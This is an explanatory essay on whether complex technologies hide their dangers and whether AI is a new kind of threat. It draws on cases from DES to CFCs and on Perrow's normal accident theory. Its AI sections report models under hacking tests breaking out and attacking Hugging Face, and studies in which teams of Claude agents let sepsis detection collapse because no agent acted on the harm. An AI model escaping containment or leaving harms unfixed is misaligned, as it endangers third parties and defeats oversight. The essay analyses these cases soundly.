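# Do more complex technologies hide their dangers, and is AI a new kind of threat?

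## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as drafting a contract or finding the fault in a program. Arguments about its dangers often treat two claims as one. The hidden-danger claim is that as technologies grow more complex, their harms become harder to foresee. The new-threat claim is that AI poses a new kind of threat, whereas earlier inventions mostly made familiar threats bigger.

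Neither claim follows from the other, though people have reason to connect them. If AI really is unlike anything before it, experience with older machines is a poor guide, and people will struggle to foresee its dangers. Two cases from the last century show that the claims are still separate.

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is an artificial hormone that dates from the late 1930s, according to *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) in the US*. Doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. It was a simple technology, one small molecule in a pill. In 1970 Herbst and colleagues, physicians in Boston, described a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women. Their hospital had no earlier cases in that age group. A year later they compared eight patients with 32 matched women who did not have the cancer. Ibarreta and Swan report in *The DES story* that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES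 while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had. The harm appeared many years after the pills were taken, in the daughters rather than the women who took them.

The danger of DES stayed hidden, yet DES was hardly a new kind of threat. It was a medicine with a terrible side effect, and the US Food and Drug Administration dealt with it in the usual way, by banning its use in pregnancy. The pill itself was simple. The human body it acted on is complex, but bodies were no more complex in 1940 than in 1840, and the hidden-danger claim is about technologies becoming more complex.

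The atomic bomb, by contrast, was a new kind of weapon whose dangers were clearly described more than five years before the first test. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two physicists working in Britain, estimated that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They expected the blast to destroy life across the centre of a big city, and wind to carry radioactive material that might kill people several miles away. They also noted that weaker doses of radiation act with a delay, so people at the edge of the danger zone would have no warning.

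The bomb is an easy case because weapons are meant to cause harm, but it is enough to refute the strongest version of the hidden-danger claim, that every new technology hides its harms better than the last. The claim could still hold as a tendency, which would take many cases to establish or refute.

### Hazard, threat, risk

Different trades use these words differently, and some of the quarrel over AI comes from that.

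A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR)'s *Definition* is narrower. It covers natural processes and human activities that may kill, injure or do damage, but excludes armed conflict. DES is a hazard under both definitions, while the use of an atomic bomb in a war is a hazard only under the wider one.

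The word "threat" is awkward because its definitions vary in breadth. IADC's *Threat* entry, from a drilling industry lexicon, includes an oil and gas standard's definition of a threat as an adversary's capability and intent to do damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term much more broadly in its computer security glossary. Its *threat* entry covers any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, and its *threat source* entry includes situations that may accidentally trigger a weakness.

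If a threat requires an adversary with intent, then an AI system that does harm nobody ordered counts as a threat only if we credit it with intentions, and the claim that AI is a new kind of threat becomes an argument about machine minds. If any circumstance that could cause harm counts, almost everything is a threat. A workable middle course is to define a threat as a source of harm together with the way it would cause that harm. Under this definition, a burglar with a crowbar and the same burglar with a copy of the front door key are two different threats.

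Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it the same way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence they wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. A risk can grow a hundredfold while the threat behind it stays the same. For example, an increase in the number of burglars with crowbars would raise the risk of burglary without creating a new threat.

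The hidden-danger claim involves two more terms. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not expect. Size alone does not produce it. A long brick wall has many parts, but they rarely affect one another in unexpected ways. A system has opacity when nobody can explain or predict its behaviour from what they know of its inside. A chemical plant can be complex without much opacity, since engineers may know every valve and still not foresee what happens when two of them stick at once. The drug DES was closer to opacity without complexity. Chemists knew the structure of the molecule, but nobody could predict from it what the drug would do to a fetus.

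### AI models, AI agents and what can go wrong with them

A present-day AI model is a computer program whose detailed rules no programmer wrote. Developers build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections. They then run an automatic procedure that uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to repeatedly adjust the strength of the connections and improve the outputs. The resulting model can write, translate and program, but it is opaque by the definition above. People understand its inner workings poorly, as Bengio and colleagues note, and even developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

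An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer. A user describes the goal in ordinary words, and the agent takes a series of actions towards it with little human involvement. An agent's mistake takes effect directly, so people have less time to step in than they do with a chatbot, whose wrong answers usually do nothing until a person acts on them.

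Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use, or misuse, is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for that purpose. They cover fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from invented facts and faulty code up to loss of control.
- Systemic risks arise from wide use across society, with no criminal and no breakdown required. The examples are lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

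The groups overlap, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Fraud with AI-generated content is well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. Bengio and colleagues' evidence on loss of control came mostly from laboratory studies and theory. They defined it strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it.

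Five months later OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had broken out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control, although the immediate consequences were limited. That description fits if loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This looser definition is also more useful, because a system can do a lot of damage before people lose control of it permanently.

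The grouping matters because AI may be a new kind of threat in some groups but not in others. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice is still a fraudster, but it is much less clear who the attacker was in the July attack.

### Three ways to miss a danger

When a technology does harm that nobody prevented, people tend to say that the danger was hidden. That lumps together three different situations:

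- The danger was unknowable: nobody could have found it with the knowledge and methods of the time.
- The danger was unexamined: somebody could have found it, but nobody looked.
- The danger was ignored: people knew and did not act.

Ignored dangers reflect failures of will, money or law, which a simpler technology would not have fixed. Unknowable and unexamined dangers both reflect failures of understanding, but people could have discovered the unexamined ones if they had looked.

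The history of DES has elements of all three. The cancer appeared when the daughters were young women, so a doctor following patients in the 1940s could not have seen it. By the 1960s the oldest daughters were reaching that age, and someone tracking them might have caught it earlier. Once Herbst and colleagues asked what the mothers had taken, forty women were enough to reveal the link.

The worst part of the DES case is the evidence that was ignored. Prescrire International's *DES* (2011) dates the evidence that the drug did not prevent miscarriages to 1953, but American doctors kept prescribing it for that purpose for another eighteen years. French doctors gave it to pregnant women until 1981, a decade after the cancer finding, and about 160,000 people in France were exposed to it before birth. A history in Limn is harsher, and describes repeated warnings in the United States that were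 disregarded from the first prescriptions in the 1940s onward.

A warning about a product doesn't prove that its danger was known. Many harmless products attract warnings too, and a warning about one side effect doesn't show that anyone knew about another. Before classifying a danger as "ignored", we need to check what the warning was about and how good the evidence was at the time, because hindsight makes nearly every danger look knowable.

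The best support for the hidden-danger claim would be evidence that the share of dangers that are unknowable grows as technologies become more complex. A long list of disasters does not help until somebody has separated the unknowable dangers from those that were merely unexamined. Some cases fall between the two but still favour the claim, because a system may have too many possible interactions for anyone to check them all. Any single danger in it could have been examined, but some are certain to be missed. Someone who rests the claim on such cases has to show that the dangers were missed because checking would have taken too many resources, not because nobody was interested.

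### Four questions about kind

A change in degree means that a known threat becomes cheaper, faster, more common or more severe. A change in kind is harder to pin down, and researchers have no agreed definition of it. Four questions make a working test:

1. Is the source new? That is, does the harm come from someone or something that could not do such harm before?
2. Is the mechanism new?
3. Is the worst outcome of another order?
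4. Do existing defences still work when people enlarge them?

The bomb that Frisch and Peierls described was a change in kind on three counts out of four. Its source, a hostile state, was old, but its mechanism was new, and so was the scale of the worst outcome, since one bomb could destroy a city centre. As for defences, Frisch and Peierls saw no shelters that would be effective and usable on a large scale, and the best reply they could think of was to threaten the enemy with a similar bomb. DES was a change in kind on one count at most, since its mechanism was arguably new but its source and remedy were those of any bad drug.

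Internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, were a new threat in some respects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan grant that the mechanism was new and that for a while it completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, which arguably makes the source of the threat new as well. After some bad years, defenders coped by doing more and better security work. Kapoor and Narayanan credit better patching, safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and payments to people who reported flaws, none of which required restricting access to computers.

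The question about defences matters most in practice, because even a familiar crime becomes a different problem when people can't scale up the defences that already work against it. Where they can scale them up, they can live with much that is new about a threat.

It is also the hardest of the four to fudge, because one can test whether a defence still works. Any mechanism can be made to look old or new by describing it more broadly or more narrowly. Voice cloning, for example, looks old if it is described as impersonation. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took AI clones of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Recognising a daughter's voice on the phone therefore no longer gives a parent much protection, but hanging up and ringing her back on her usual number still does.

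### Who holds which view

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reduced the dispute to whether AI is "normal". On one side he put Narayanan and Kapoor, who class AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. On the other he put those who expect AI to start improving itself and far surpass human abilities, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* places within 2 to 10 years. Thompson counts serious harms as normal too, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, an early period of safety chaos, and arms races between attack and defence.

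According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he finds AI's economic effects normal so far but its risks abnormal, because they emerge without warning and are unknown even to the developers. This joins the two claims into one argument, that AI is a different kind of thing because nobody can see what is coming. DES is a reason to doubt that this conclusion follows.

The word "normal" is ambiguous here. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), was unsure what it could mean, given that electricity and the internet transformed the world. The camps also don't simply accept both claims or reject both. Narayanan and Kapoor resist the claim that AI is a new kind of threat, but they do not say that AI will be easy to foresee. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". The AI Futures Project comes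 close to the opposite combination, since its members expect something without precedent yet publish forecasts of when it will arrive.

Others take up only one of the claims. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) focuses on how well people understand the technology, calling AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan addresses the worst outcome. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk after the Hugging Face attack, he said AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens were to land tomorrow. He named biological and nuclear war as the dangers of that scale that people do understand.

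## Why would a more complex system hide its dangers?

The best-known argument that complexity itself hides danger grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 one of its reactors lost cooling water, and more than half of the core melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow wanted to know how a few small faults could cause a meltdown. He published his answer, normal accident theory, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and later summarised it, with some second thoughts, in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

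Perrow argues that everything in a system can fail, including the design, the equipment and the people running it. Engineers add alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns, which deal well with one failure at a time. But two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, can combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered, so the operators cannot make sense of what they see. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Perrow calls this a system accident. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare they are.

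In this theory, interactive complexity makes a danger hard to see and tight coupling makes it hard to stop. Perrow placed industries on a chart according to both:

| | Mostly simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

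When part of a dam gives way, everyone understands what has happened, but nobody can hold back the water. In a university, almost anything can affect anything else, but problems are easier to work around. If a lecturer falls ill, for example, a colleague can take the class. Perrow worried about systems whose failures are both hard to understand and hard to stop.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

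The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. That water passed its heat to a second circuit, which made steam for the turbine. A reactor core keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so it still needs water around it.

1. At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. Backup pumps started, and the operators saw that they were running. But somebody had left valves closed further along the pipes, so no water got through.
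2. The heat had nowhere to go and the pressure around the core rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out and the reactor shut down automatically, both as designed.
3. Once the pressure had dropped, the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the indicator light for the valve showed only that a signal to close had gone out. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.
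4. Emergency pumps began forcing water in. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core itself, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. Water was now boiling around the core, and the steam pushed water up into that tank, so the gauge showed plenty. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, and they cut back the emergency pumps.
5. The water sank below the top of the core, which overheated. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong, and the operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted without that newcomer.

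He counts four failures, any of which the operators would have handled easily on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

This is good evidence for his mechanism, but weaker evidence that the danger was unknowable. The combination of failures had not been examined, but at least one warning was ignored. The relief valve had stuck open at the same reactor a year earlier, which is why the control room had the light. Perrow writes that the designers had not conceived of steam pockets producing misleading readings. However, the company running the plant believed that cooling water had reached boiling point in an incident the year before, and it did not stress the hazard to the operators.

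### When a safeguard adds to the danger

The indicator light is a small example of one of Perrow's most disputed ideas, that precautions can create new kinds of accidents because they add parts and connections. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives a larger example from Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) described how the layers of defence that protect a plant against single failures also make it opaque to the people who run it. Faults can sit in these layers for years without visible effect, until a local event triggers them. He cites an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most came from maintenance,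 or from decisions that managers and organisations had made long before.

James Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee every event that could trigger an accident. But people with enough access and knowledge can look for the dormant faults in a system, so a good part of the hidden danger is knowable but hasn't been examined.

He also noted that a simpler system probably needs fewer faults to produce an accident, because it has fewer defences. A heavily defended plant can therefore have fewer accidents than a crude one, even though its remaining dangers are harder to see. People who argue about whether complexity is "dangerous" often confuse how frequently accidents happen with how visible the dangers are. The claim that complexity hides danger depends only on visibility.

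### Counting the combinations

The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten parts make 45 pairs, while a hundred parts make 4,950, or 110 times as many.

A patient engineer could check all 4,950 pairs of parts in a hundred-part system, but that would not cover an accident like Three Mile Island, which took four failures. If every part is either on or off, n parts have 2ⁿ possible states, which is 1,024 for ten parts and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A computer testing a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to test every state of the hundred-part system.

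This calculation badly overstates the problem for a sensibly designed machine. Suppose engineers put the hundred parts into ten modules of ten, and each module can affect the others only through a single on-off signal. They can test the 1,024 states of each module separately, then the 1,024 combinations of the ten signals. That makes 11,264 tests, which a computer could run in a morning.

The saving depends on the modules really being separate. Suppose a rocket joint has two seals and each fails once in a thousand launches. If the failures are independent, both seals will fail once in a million launches. If cold weather affects both, the true figure could be far closer to one in a thousand. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger as an example of wrongly assuming that failures are independent.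 The primary seal's failure led its backup to fail, and confidence in the backup had contributed to the decision to launch in the cold.

Designers also connect parts of a system on purpose, because keeping them separate costs money. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in one stage can then disrupt the other.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

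Perrow later suggested adding global financial markets to his list of risky systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, explained the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

The main share indices were already down more than 4% that day. A large investor then began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The investor used an automated program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

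Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long. There weren't enough other buyers to take the contracts off them. From 2:41 to 2:44 the price of the futures fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which also quotes the official report. The high-frequency traders then started selling to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

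The danger came from how these programs interacted, though each was doing what its owners had set it to do. Passing the same contracts back and forth raised the trading volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster when volume rises.

The indices fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered all but 348 of them by the close. The slide in the E-Mini ended when an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds, which is too short a time for anyone to diagnose a market.

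CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on the big seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. If the sale was that ordinary, Perrow's case looks stronger, because his theory is that ordinary causes can have extraordinary effects. Even so, a careful reviewer could have asked beforehand whether a selling program should ignore price.

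### Too early to know, too late to change

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are already running. In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a problem that starts much earlier and affects simple technologies too. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young and people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it by then.

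The hormone DES fits this description even though it was simple, and any drug that acts on unborn children could have the same long delay. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore a reason to expect late discoveries from all sorts of technology, and doesn't by itself imply that complex ones will produce more of them. But complexity can lengthen the wait, because an accident that needs four faults to coincide may not happen until there are dozens of plants.

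American nuclear power is a plausible example of both problems. Perrow describes how the industry took a reactor design from the navy, where it was smaller and safer, and scaled it up to save money. Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient. Once the United States had a fleet of the larger reactors, switching to another design would have been very expensive.

Collingridge's remedies do not require anyone to predict the harm. As Genus and Stirling explain, he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people have misjudged them. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge units and expensive infrastructure.

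### The case against Perrow

Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents, and his critics asked why some of them have so few. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and similar operations with long safety records, which they called high-reliability organisations. They attributed these records to technical expertise, stable procedures, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. On this view, people find the dangers of a complex system in time if they look hard enough.

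In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. He found the high-reliability account inadequate, because training was often ineffective and organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew counterproductive lessons. Perrow welcomed this finding. But no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that this record could be evidence of amazing luck or of robust defences, and there is no obvious test to tell which.

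Leveson, a safety engineer, and her colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability school. They argue that Perrow defines complexity and coupling too vaguely, then treats all systems in an industry as equally complex and equally coupled. His chart puts aircraft in the most dangerous corner, though airliners have a remarkably low accident rate, and places mining lower despite its terrible safety record. He rates space missions as tightly coupled, but engineers deliberately design spacecraft to be loosely coupled. Air traffic control is also a poor example for the high-reliability school, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and left ample space between aircraft so that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

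Perrow anticipated part of this problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce. He admitted that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because he already knew they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular. He asked for tests with better measures on systems he had not studied. In 2001 he cited Wolf and Berniker's research on chemical plants, which he said supported and extended the theory.

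Leveson also argues that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. On NASA's Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had met its specification.

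This is a fair criticism of Perrow, who defined accidents in terms of failures. But it strengthens the claim that complexity hides danger, because engineers who look only for broken parts will miss an accident in which nothing breaks. Leveson and colleagues think his basic argument about complexity "seems obvious and correct", but they deny that any industry has to accept that complexity, because engineers can choose simpler and more loosely coupled designs. They also doubt that lessons from high-reliability organisations apply widely, since the organisations studied had nearly complete technical knowledge of stable operations, and few businesses do.

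The most damaging evidence comes from Perrow himself, who re-examined Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill and concluded that none of them was truly a system accident. In each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He thought that ordinary component failures were vastly more frequent than system accidents, and that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less so. The computer date change in the year 2000 made equipment fail in many places, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

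He did not find this reassuring. A catastrophe requires many conditions to coincide, including the wind direction and the number of people nearby, so a short list of catastrophes may be a poor guide to how many systems could produce one. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions.

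### Teams of AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents can run the same job about thirty times with one worker and then about thirty times with nine, which Perrow could never do.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost within $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which exceeded the total budget of $100,000. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

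In the team version, a manager agent split the work into eight pieces and handed each to a coding agent. The coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gaps were 36 and 35 points for two other models, and only about 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

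On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing it only on the news task would not have revealed how badly its team would do with sepsis patients. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes more generally that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

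One explanation is that complexity hides the danger, since an agent working on one of eight pieces may be unable to see a problem in the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues favour another, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points. It fell to 17 points after adjusting for differences in testing and noticing, and to 4 after also adjusting for attempts to fix the harm. Together these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

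On those figures, agents' failure to act explained more of the gap than their failure to see the danger. The split is rough, because it depends on the order in which the behaviours enter the calculation. The results on remedies also support this. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, but naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, usually did. Adding a written safety specification made that remedy more dependable. The team still had nine agents and eight pieces of work, so the division of labour cannot have been the whole problem. But a safety lead also looks at the complete program, so the remedy makes dangers easier to see as well as making someone responsible for them. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

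Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In their 77 scenarios, users had to share a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could talk to each other. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

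Some of this looks like diffused responsibility again. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, urgent patients sometimes gave their details over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Firmer instructions to book urgent patients and follow through raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

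The group orders went wrong for a different reason. When a user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish, that user's agent nearly always passed it on to the agent placing the order. But in a third to a half of cases, the second agent placed the order before the message had reached its working context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with the checkout reserved for a lead agent, and the request was met in 47.4% of them, hardly more than the 45.5% in a plain rerun. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. This is a coupling problem, and the remedy resembles the five-second pause on the futures exchange.

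*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clearer example of interaction. In its experiment, groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, and each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition all nine members of a group got the same number, and in the other each got a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. With one of the models, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the numbers matched and 7.25 when they differed, presumably because agents with identical information made the same choice and interfered with one another. The worse groups only lost output and harmed nobody, but an inspector who checked the agents one at a time would have found no difference between them and the better groups.

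## Were past dangers missed because they were hard to understand?

If complexity hides danger, people should have taken longer to recognise the dangers of complicated technologies than those of simple ones. Five well-documented cases allow a rough check. Three are materials that harmed people or the atmosphere: asbestos, leaded petrol and CFC gases. The other two come from the American nuclear weapons programme, whose physicists checked for one possible danger before their first test and overlooked another nine years later.

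### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed over 100 products from it. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles.

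Nobody refuted Deane. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. No one checked the story. Murray added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada had enough evidence of the danger to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

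In the first proper health study, in 1930, two British government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those who had worked for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the sample did not include people who had left through ill health. Britain brought in dust rules in 1931 but prosecuted only two offenders in the next 37 years.

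For lung scarring, the danger was ignored. Deane had even proposed the kind of death statistics that would have settled the matter, and collecting them required no advanced science.

Deane did not warn of the cancers that asbestos causes. Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Some patients' only exposure was playing on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure could be enough, and the disease took about 40 years to appear.

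Asbestos also interacted with smoking. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and both together by over 50. As smoking spread, it became harder to tell how many lung cancers asbestos had caused.

Gee and Greenberg describe another trap, which they call the "latency lacuna". Evidence of harm reflected factory conditions 20 or 40 years earlier, and factories had gradually become less dusty since then. Someone could always reply that current dust levels were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for another few decades. This can happen with any slow-acting hazard if the technology keeps changing.

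But by 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain and the European Union did not fully ban it until 1998 and 1999. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop petrol igniting too early in its engines. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead prevented this. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind.

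Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how quickly the warnings came. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the head of the service asked the company about the health effects, Midgley replied that it had given the question very serious thought but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

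About a dozen workers died of lead poisoning within two years of the start of production of the lead additive for petrol. Others hallucinated insects so often that they called one plant "the house of butterflies". New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal experiments that indicated no risk to the public, but General Motors had paid for the work, and the company making the additive had the right to approve drafts. Critics, including the Surgeon General, objected that the experiments used too few animals for too short a time.

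At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be used almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 55 years later. The United States and then Europe began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and 1980s. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that removing lead from petrol took about 60 years, compared with two years to introduce it.

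Clark and Henderson knew that lead was a cumulative poison, but not that amounts too small to cause obvious symptoms could permanently harm children's thinking and attention. That danger went unexamined because, for decades, almost all the research came from the industry or scientists it sponsored. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people had hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than people did before the industrial revolution.

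### CFCs

Midgley went on to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. People thought CFCs were harmless, and they practically were to anyone standing next to a refrigerator, because they don't burn and are far less poisonous than the refrigerants they replaced.

CFCs are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over many years they drift up to the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up.

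Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in 1974, over 40 years after CFCs went on sale. Ordinary safety tests could not have revealed the problem, because it came from the same stability that made the gases safe indoors. Around 1930, chemists could hardly have discovered the danger, since they could not measure such faint traces in the air and did not know how chlorine attacks ozone. By 1970, scientists could perhaps have found it if they had looked. They already feared that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says that important clues about CFCs may have gone unnoticed before 1974.

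Governments then acted faster on CFCs than they had on asbestos and lead. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed voluntary limits on production in 1979. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control CFCs. The Open University says they did so before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and without any definitive example of harm to people or ecosystems.

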